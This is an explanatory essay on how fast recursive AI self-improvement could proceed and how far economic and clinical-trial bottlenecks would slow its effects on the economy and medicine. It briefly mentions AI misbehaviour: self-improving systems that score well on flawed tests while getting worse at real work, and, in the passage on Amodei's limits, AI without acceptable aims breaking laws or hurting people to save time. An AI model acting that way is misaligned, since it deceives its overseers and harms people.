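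Ord considers it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can approach zero. An AI can redesign its own harness within seconds, but he expects that to stop helping soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would begin at its human-driven exponential rate, then grow faster than exponentially for a while as AI takes over and the rounds shorten. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would settle into a new, much steeper exponential, and it would level off when AI approached some limit of its hardware, algorithms or data.

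This rules out very little that would matter in practice. A laboratory that completed a round of improvement every three months would make its AI 16 times as capable in a year if each round doubled capability, and 10,000 times as capable if each round increased it tenfold. Ord himself warns that even running human-speed progress ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

### Harder ideas and scarce compute

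METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, according to Lorica. Sceptics are mostly concerned with the longer term. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth in machine intelligence is implausible because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The history of computer hardware, farming and drug development supports him, since each field has needed many more researchers just to keep progressing at the same rate.

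The returns to research effort already include this, because β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If r is above 1, AI labour would multiply faster than the difficulty grows. That is a good reply if the estimates are right and stay right, but nobody has tested them under anything like these conditions. They come from periods when the research workforce grew far more slowly than it would in an explosion, and even a million extra researchers would help little with problems that must be solved one after another. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers have physical limits. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against an endless explosion than against one that lasts a few years.

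A more immediate limit is the computing power needed for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold but the stock of chips stayed fixed, they would all have to share the same capacity for testing their ideas. Whether this would stop the explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, clever design can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, adding researchers soon stops helping.

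*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of the model gave 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Another gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would almost certainly prevent one.

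The two versions differ in how experiments are counted. In the first, researchers need computing power, whatever the size of each experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they could use it in place of people. In the second, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

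Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no data on how much compute most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially problematic for the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove the bottleneck in that version, since they would reduce the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion.

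The best hope of escaping this constraint is to learn more from small experiments, which AI might get much better at. Only the companies' own records could show how much researchers can learn without running full-size experiments.

### What AI cannot yet do, and what takes months

If people still have to do 10% of the research at their old speed, the research as a whole can never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI does the other 90% instantly. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic already ran into it when Claude began to produce much more code and the people reviewing it became the bottleneck.

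Judgement may be a harder bottleneck to remove. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that great new ideas arrive only years apart. It adds that research judgement may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. Chan and colleagues cite economic work in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough. However, that work covers automating hardware research as well as software research, and they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult. Amdahl's law implies that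 progress under partial automation is a poor guide to progress under full automation, because research could look only modestly faster until the last few human tasks are automated and then speed up abruptly.

Large training runs can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't by itself shorten them. This is the most obvious limit on how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Developers can partly avoid it by improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of capability sooner. Nobody knows how much either method can help. A company may also prefer to use its efficiency gains to build a more capable model that takes just as long to train.

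Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available language models, uses the term "lossy self-improvement" for a process in which AI helps to build better AI but friction cancels part of the gain. Progress then depends on how large the loss is relative to the gain. For example, if each round improves a system by 50% and then loses 10% of the result to new faults, the system ends up 35% better each time and the gains compound, but if each round adds only 10%, the same loss leaves it 1% worse than before.

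Faults of this kind are common in existing experiments. Liu and colleagues describe how noisy feedback can lead an agent to change the wrong component, and how successive changes can damage abilities it already had. Developers can test every new version and discard the bad ones, so losses don't have to accumulate. But they can only catch the faults their tests measure, and a system that does well on a flawed test may be getting worse at the real work.

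### Skills that need the outside world

The last friction is that AI might improve quickly at only some kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration in AI capability appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking an answer is easy. Learning to run a company or treat patients well requires acting and then waiting, often for months, to see what happens. Much of what people learn this way is never written down, so more compute cannot supply it. Ord suspects that even unlimited compute might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose results can't be clearly scored.

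AI research largely avoids the problem of slow feedback from the outside world. An AI agent can change training code, run it and see within hours whether the new model is better. Slow feedback in other fields would still hold back the whole process if AI research required general skill, but the record so far suggests that a system can be excellent at programming and experiments while remaining mediocre at much else. An intelligence explosion would therefore most likely be uneven, with AI improving rapidly in software and mathematics and more slowly wherever feedback takes months.

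## How quickly would better AI change the world outside the laboratory?

An AI that improved rapidly at software and mathematics would still depend on laboratories, building sites, permits and customers for most of what its proponents hope to achieve. Faster thinking would save little time on projects where experiments, construction or approvals take up most of the schedule.

### Amdahl's law in a ten-year project

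Suppose a project takes ten years. People spend four of them thinking (planning, calculating, interpreting results) and six building things and waiting for experiments to finish. AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the four years to about two weeks, so the project would take just over six years. AI that thinks a million times faster would save only another two weeks, because no AI, however clever, could shorten the six years of building and waiting by thinking alone.

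Amdahl's law, which also limits partly automated AI research, gives the general rule. If a share p of the work becomes n times faster and the rest stays as it was, the speed-up of the whole job is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If thinking takes up 40% of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.66 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that to 1.67.

The law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. With enough laboratories, AI could start a thousand such projects tomorrow, and the world would see few results for six years and then a great many. The law also takes the six years of building and waiting as fixed. If AI also halved that time, the project would take about three years, while speeding up the thinking even further would save at most another two weeks. Most of the disagreement about AI's effects on the world is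 about how long the building and waiting must take.

Speeding up one part of a job can also create a backlog in another. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, a Claude model found more than ten thousand serious security flaws. The slow part of the work is now repairing flaws.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei makes a similar argument using marginal returns, the economic term for the extra benefit from one more unit of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is small once every plane has one. Amodei suggests working out the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

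He lists five things that can keep those returns low. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each depends on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better until somebody built a bigger accelerator. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

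The fourth limit comes from people, including their laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, even though both work. This limit partly depends on alignment, because an AI without acceptable aims would be willing to break laws or hurt people to save time. The last limit is physical law, which nobody can change.

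Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, but he thinks most will weaken as AI finds ways around them. AI might design tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals, or help to improve the clinical trial system. This is plausible, but his view is hard to test because a disappointing first few years would be consistent with it. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks even this is too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident there are no ways to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. That's fair, but being unable to rule out shortcuts is a poor reason to expect them soon.

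Anthropic thinks RSI could deliver many of the benefits Amodei describes, some of them quickly. But it also expects bottlenecks to determine how fast most people feel the world changing, even though it has good commercial reasons to promise quick benefits. More intelligence would not let researchers see what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or let a country hold an election earlier than its constitution allows.

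### The economists' weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies. Two tasks are complements if doing more of one can't make up for doing too little of the other. A restaurant with one waiter can't serve many more dinners by hiring a hundred cooks. Among complements, the scarcest task limits total output and is called a weak link. This idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

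Two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to those tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 when they are complements. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2% richer.

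The table shows total output as a multiple of today's for three values of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The middle row is their rough estimate for all work a person could do remotely on a computer.

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

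At their preferred value, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But the result depends heavily on σ, especially once machines do most of the work. Economists can estimate σ only from economies organised around human workers, and it might be higher in an economy organised around AI. The formula also leaves out some gains, such as the extra output if office workers who lost their jobs to AI moved into nursing or construction.

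Jones and Tonetti also simulate how growth would change as machines took over more tasks, including research. If AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, growth in US income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In a much faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this scenario puts growth at 4.2% in 2020, about twice the normal US rate, so its dates are not forecasts.

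The historical half of the paper explains why the number of automated tasks matters so much. Between 1950 and 2023, machines improved at their tasks far faster than people improved at theirs. Yet Jones and Tonetti calculate that the US private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as they did. Their measurements are shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum gap between the rates at which machines and people improved falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

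The history of computing offers simpler evidence for weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's work, adds that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. It also warns that measures of economic growth could miss some of AI's most important benefits, such as extra years of healthy life.

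Jones still considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate. He expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

### Why adoption might take decades

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation (turning the methods into useful products), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (its spread through the economy). Each stage has its own speed limit. They predict that AI will most likely transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Although they call AI "normal", they expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

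Adoption is slow partly because someone has to check the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) criticises recent economic models for overlooking this and assuming that automated work turns into economic value without friction. Companies also do a lot of work that nobody has written down. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and that people will be left with the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He therefore expects no sudden break even if AI can do every specified task in most office jobs.

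In Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI models will keep getting better quickly. But he argues that companies must still deal with courts, regulators, old computer systems and office politics to use them. AI might avoid some bottlenecks by inventing new ways of making things, as Indian drug companies did in the 1990s when they found much cheaper manufacturing processes. Even then, it took years of trial and negotiation with regulators before those processes changed the industry. Krier thinks very high economic growth may be coming, but he doesn't expect an explosive take-off of the wider economy this decade.

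The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument in a 2025 blog post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. Industries that become more productive tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products get cheaper. Over time, slow-moving sectors such as government make up a larger share. AI could therefore revolutionise the most adaptable industries but have only a modest effect on the economy as a whole.

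These delays may hold back AI's benefits more than its harms. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Jones adds that weak links may even make some dangers arrive sooner, since breaking a single link can be enough to cause harm. A criminal using AI with superhuman programming ability could hack the financial system while hospitals were still deciding which AI products to buy.

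### Robots, AI-run firms and an industrial explosion

People who expect much faster change doubt that it would depend on existing organisations adapting to AI. A company that used AI in every role from the start would have no staff to retrain. It could work day and night and run thousands of copies of its best AI worker. If it was good enough, it would take customers from slower rivals, and the economy could change without most existing firms learning to use AI well.

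A company made only of software can't do physical work, so the fast view also relies on robots. Anthropic thinks capable robotics might follow RSI quickly, with costs falling as it improves. If robots could build more robots, as Altman suggests, physical industry would have its own feedback loop. Proponents call the result an "industrial explosion". Its speed would depend mostly on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of robots, factories and power plants takes to build another of the same size. With a doubling time of one year, industry would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, compared with only fourfold if the doubling time were five years.

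In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do every task, because output then depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are. But if people always have to do even 5% of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the two groups' disagreement largely to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, a rate at which the economy would double in less than three years.

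Krier accepts part of the fast view. He imagines someone instructing an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The AI pays a second AI to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the copper and silicon, and the third pays a fourth to build a reactor for the mining equipment. The machines exchange trillions of dollars with no human customers to slow them down. But the cure must still work in human bodies, meet legal requirements and satisfy people that its risks are acceptable, so Krier concludes that human time would still slow the process. This is a good reason to expect the cure to arrive slowly, but a weaker reason to expect slow industrial growth, because nearly all the activity in his example takes place among machines. The stronger reason to expect slow industrial growth is that mines and power plants need land, permits and connections to existing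 grids.

Anyone who argues that an industrial explosion is likely would have to show that machines could handle the entire chain of production, including mining, chipmaking and repairs, and could double their own stock within a year or two. A single step that machines could not do or speed up could slow the whole chain. For example, if a new copper mine took ten years to open and nothing could replace copper, more robots would not help much.

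The sceptics would have to show that such bottlenecks would survive even when removing them was worth trillions of dollars. History only partly supports that claim. Electricity took decades to transform factories because people had to work out how to redesign them, but AI might do much of that work itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) concedes that his framework applies only until some break with the past, which he says RSI might cause. Still, he argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

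### Solved theorems and ordinary growth

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes two of AI's mathematical results from 2026. By September, AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

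The effects on business were much smaller. According to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, a quarter of US businesses used AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that this share had stopped growing.

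The wider economy also looked normal. Kapoor and Narayanan, citing the journalist Derek Thompson, reported in May that US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Average growth with low unemployment suggests that output per worker had not jumped.

Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies release software moderately faster than before, but it is unclear how much better off their users are. Weak links within each company can explain that result, whereas slow adoption can't, because these companies adopted AI quickly.

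The sceptics would expect the gap between the mathematics and the economic figures, because AI's own ability is almost the only thing holding it back in mathematics, while many other things also hold it back in most businesses.

But the gap is also consistent with the fast view. If the big gains come only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, the economy should look fairly ordinary until shortly before it changes. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy on its way to explosive growth is indistinguishable for 75 years from one whose growth will eventually fall to a low rate. The businesses surveyed were using AI that could not run a whole company or build a factory, so their results are poor evidence about AI that could.

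The figures do count against the idea that brilliant AI would transform an economy within months simply by existing. Deciding between the fast and slow views would require evidence from places where AI faces fewer human bottlenecks. If firms with almost no employees began to take large markets from ordinary ones, or if robot makers needed less and less human labour to double their output, the fast view would become much more likely. If companies used very capable AI for years and their profits barely changed, that would favour the slow view.

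### Are the sceptics arguing only about speed?

The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent, but he thinks his fellow sceptics have proved less than they often suppose. He divides the fast view into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce AI far more capable than any human, and such AI will rapidly transform the world. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower, AI more uneven and the transformation more gradual. Since he thinks none of them refutes the fast view outright, he argues that societies should take it seriously when making decisions.

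He also cites a 2022 tournament in which a group of forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will be unable to do. But the forecast was about capability, and people who correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics may still misjudge how fast hospitals and building firms change.

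Williams is right about most of the sceptics discussed here. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a transformation, Krier thinks growth may become very high, and Jones thinks it could accelerate. None of their arguments depends on AI progress stopping soon. If they are right about the bottlenecks, people will still have to prepare for a very different economy, but they will have longer to do it.

Even so, weak links can affect the long-run outcome as well as the speed. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do a small share of the essential tasks, the economy becomes several times richer and growth then slows to a pace limited by human work. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. Nobody knows which case is more realistic.

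Speed also matters a great deal to the claim that RSI would *quickly* lead to good outcomes, because a cure that arrives in forty years instead of four is of little use to someone who is seriously ill today. "Directionally correct" here means only that AI will become far more capable and greatly change the world, which leaves open whether the outcome would be good.

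## Would self-improving AI cure most diseases quickly?

Medicine is a good test of AI companies' claims because the heads of these companies promise better medicine more often than almost anything else. Nearly all new drugs also go through the same series of tests, so we can estimate how much time better AI could save.

### One drug from target to patient

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and test the best candidates on cells and animals. In a phase 1 trial, researchers then give the drug to a small group of people to check that it is safe. Phase 2 is the first test of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 repeats the test on hundreds or thousands of them. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, then decides whether the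 company may sell the drug.

Clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug, according to the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo's *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026). Historically, about half of drugs passed phase 1 and 40% passed phase 2, according to ProMarket, an economics publication. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives a pass rate of 57.8% for phase 3. The other figures in the table are round numbers for a typical drug, and real drugs vary widely.

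| Stage | Time | Chance of passing | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a compound | 4 years | varies | about 18 months in the best-known case |
| Tests on animals | 1 year | varies | little |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 50% | more drugs pass |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 40% | no clear change |
| Phase 3 | 3 years | 58% | too early to know |
| Review by the regulator | 1 year | 90% | little |

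The stages add up to 13 years. Multiplying the four chances gives about 10%, which matches Teslo's figure for drugs that enter trials. Each phase costs more than the last because later trials treat more people for longer. ProMarket puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of which goes on trials and the drugs that fail in them.

AI has shortened the first stage most. The drug company Insilico Medicine used it to find the target and the compound for rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease. This took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own paper. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the industry standard. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that its projects now take 13 months on average to produce a candidate.

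The next table shows how long the whole process would take if AI speeded up discovery alone, and then if trials got shorter too.

| Scenario | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 13 years | none |
| Discovery as fast as rentosertib's | 10.5 years | 1.2 times |
| Instant discovery | 9 years | 1.4 times |
| Instant discovery, trials twice as fast | 5.5 years | 2.4 times |
| Instant discovery, all trials finished in one year | 3 years | 4.3 times |

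As Amdahl's law implies, most of the possible saving would have to come from shorter trials.

### Eroom's law

The history of drug research also gives reason to doubt that better discovery tools are enough. Between 1950 and 2010, many of the field's tools became orders of magnitude cheaper. Yet the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. It halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell, an equity analyst, and his colleagues described this trend in 2012. It is known as Eroom's law, which reverses the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, about the steady improvement of computer chips.

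Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. As the consultancy Capgemini explains, a new drug has to outperform older ones that work very well and cost little. Regulators have also become more cautious over time, and companies tended to add people and money to projects without much thought about the return. The last cause was too much faith in brute force, such as testing huge numbers of compounds against a single protein and hoping that the successful ones would work in a whole body. Better AI might correct this last problem, but it could make the Beatles problem worse, since every excellent drug raises the standard for the next.

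In the last decade the decline seems to have eased. Teslo attributes this partly to genetics, which has helped companies choose better targets. She also credits a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often accept less evidence because patients have few alternatives. The role of genetics is encouraging for AI's supporters because better knowledge led to more drugs per dollar. The shift in focus mainly shows that lighter evidence requirements help.

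The recovery may not last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, found that efficiency had recently stabilised but put the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that Scannell's own update showed the decline in efficiency continuing, and that drug approvals remain around 50 a year.

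Eroom's law is strong evidence that cheaper research tools don't automatically produce more medicines. It is weaker evidence about AI that could improve every stage of drug development, including choosing targets and designing trials. It also counts drug approvals and doesn't measure how much good each drug does.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

In 2026, when the AI publication Transformer examined the promise that AI would cure cancer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. The label is vague, because the FDA does not record whether a company used AI to find a drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 "AI-enabled" treatments that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1.

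Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is one of the drugs nearest to approval, but whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. The programme that produced it relied heavily on computer simulation of molecules, which some people count as AI and others do not. In June 2026 it beat a rival drug in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). Its phase 3 trials covered nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). The FDA should decide on it by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026), about six months after starting its review. So for some drugs, the regulator's final review is already a small part of the wait.

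Rentosertib is a clearer case of AI design and has the best published evidence. It is being tested for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised phase 2a trial in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. According to BiopharmaTrend, the trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and gave them either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* adds that treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, patients kept taking their usual medicines, and the rare side effects included liver damage.

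The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo. The difference of about 119 mL would matter to patients if confirmed. But each group had only about 18 people, and AJMC, a medical news site, gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group alone from a loss of 116 mL to a gain of 76 mL. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive. The trial is promising but much too small and short to establish that the drug works.

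In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. Patients will take it for 52 weeks, according to 中财网's *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026). The phase 2a results had come out about fifteen months earlier, a gap nearly as long as the search for the target and the compound.

AI seems to help drugs most in phase 1, the easiest stage of clinical trials. ProMarket reports a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% passed phase 1, compared with half of drugs historically, but only about 40% passed phase 2, the same as other drugs. The phase 2 figure is based on even fewer molecules, so it could easily change. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also describes a drug for the nerve disease ALS that acted on a target identified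 by AI but failed to get beyond an early trial.

This pattern makes sense because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which depends a lot on its chemistry, while phase 2 tests whether the target was the right one, which depends on understanding the disease. The improvement in phase 1 alone would also save fairly little. At historical rates, one approved drug requires about ten phase 1 trials, five phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials. If 85% of drugs passed phase 1, developers would need only six phase 1 trials per approval, but they would still need five phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials, which cost far more.

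### What OpenAI's protein designs add

General-purpose AI can now do some of the work of specialised systems. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets in the laboratory, with at least one success for each target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, although the targets may not have been equally difficult.

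GPT-6 got better results when it started from molecules that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (very small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound their targets.

An 11% success rate is quite good at this stage, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs in one batch and keep the ones that work. About 10% of drugs succeed in human trials, where such a rate is ruinous because a single failure can take years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Besides binding to its target, a drug must reach the right tissue, avoid harming the patient and act on a target that drives the disease.

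### Teslo's case that trials and rules are the limit

Teslo argues that trials, manufacturing and regulation will hold medicine back more than ever in the age of AI. One of her examples is a baby known as KJ, born with a dangerous genetic disease. In 2025 doctors treated him with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, after a team had built an editor for his mutation in about six months. Teslo says the scientists have all the science they need to help the next child, but cannot easily do it because each treatment costs so much to manufacture, partly due to regulatory requirements.

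Her other main example is China, where companies can test new drugs in people sooner. Western drug companies often buy the rights to promising drugs from smaller firms, and Teslo says the share of these deals made with Chinese firms rose from zero to more than half in about a decade. Science Friday's *China's booming biotech, from a brain implant to drug discovery* (2026) reports that China's share of newly discovered drug molecules rose from about 8% to over 40% in the same period, and that China now runs more trials than either the United States or Europe. China also trained many more scientists and invested heavily in the industry, so faster trials don't explain all of this growth.

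Speed also has risks. Impact Ethics' *The M Case* (2026) describes a death in a Chinese trial of base editing, the same technology that saved KJ. Doctors started it as an "investigator-initiated" trial, which does not need approval from the national drug regulator. Times Higher Education's *Child's death spotlights clinical trial concerns in China* reports that the published paper on a gene-editing treatment mentioned neither a child's death nor problems in earlier animal tests. Hiding a death also slows research, because other scientists cannot learn from it.

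KJ's case only partly supports Teslo. Building a treatment for one child in six months took great scientific skill, and better AI might also make the manufacturing cheaper. But AI could not by itself change the rules that add to the cost.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that as AI gets better at designing drugs, clinical trials might take one year. Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to show that the drug works. Even if a drug is certain to work, its trial still has to recruit patients, treat them and follow up with them.

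Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, is her best evidence. Results in rats predict unusually well how people will respond to these drugs, so 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late development. Because fractures are rare, a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap generic drugs probably discourage investors too, but the high success rate clearly hasn't made the trials short.

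Amodei's view is stronger than Teslo allows, however. For many outcomes, the number of patients a trial needs is proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect relative to the natural variation between patients. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, and recruiting them takes less time and money. The first Covid vaccines prevented most cases of a common infection, so a trial of more than 40,000 people produced a clear answer within about four months. If AI designed drugs with very large effects, many trials would need fewer patients.

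Clinical trials would shorten least when the outcome they measure takes years to appear. If a disease takes ten years to disable people, researchers can't tell in the first year whether a drug has prevented disability, however well it works.

### Biomarkers, simulations and new rules

One way to avoid that wait is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Teslo supports this, citing a study of cancer research in which surrogate endpoints supported about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study also estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%.

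But a bad surrogate can kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predicted death. A large trial then found that patients taking the drugs were more likely to die. AI could find better biomarkers, but somebody still has to check them against what eventually happens to patients. Persuading regulators to accept bone density as a marker in osteoporosis took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow procedure more than on scientific difficulty.

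A more ambitious idea is to replace some trials with simulations of the body. Transformer explains why this is harder than predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from a huge public collection of measured protein shapes, but no such collection exists for the more than 200 diseases called cancer. Nobody has equations for the body like those that weather forecasters use for the atmosphere. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers cannot simply watch a tumour change cell by cell.

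Very capable AI would learn more from existing data and choose better experiments. It would still need measurements from people, and Teslo points out that these come largely from trials. A fair test of a simulation would be to have it predict the results of a few dozen phase 2 trials before they finished. If it were nearly always right, regulators would have a good reason to ask for smaller trials, but collecting that evidence would take several years.

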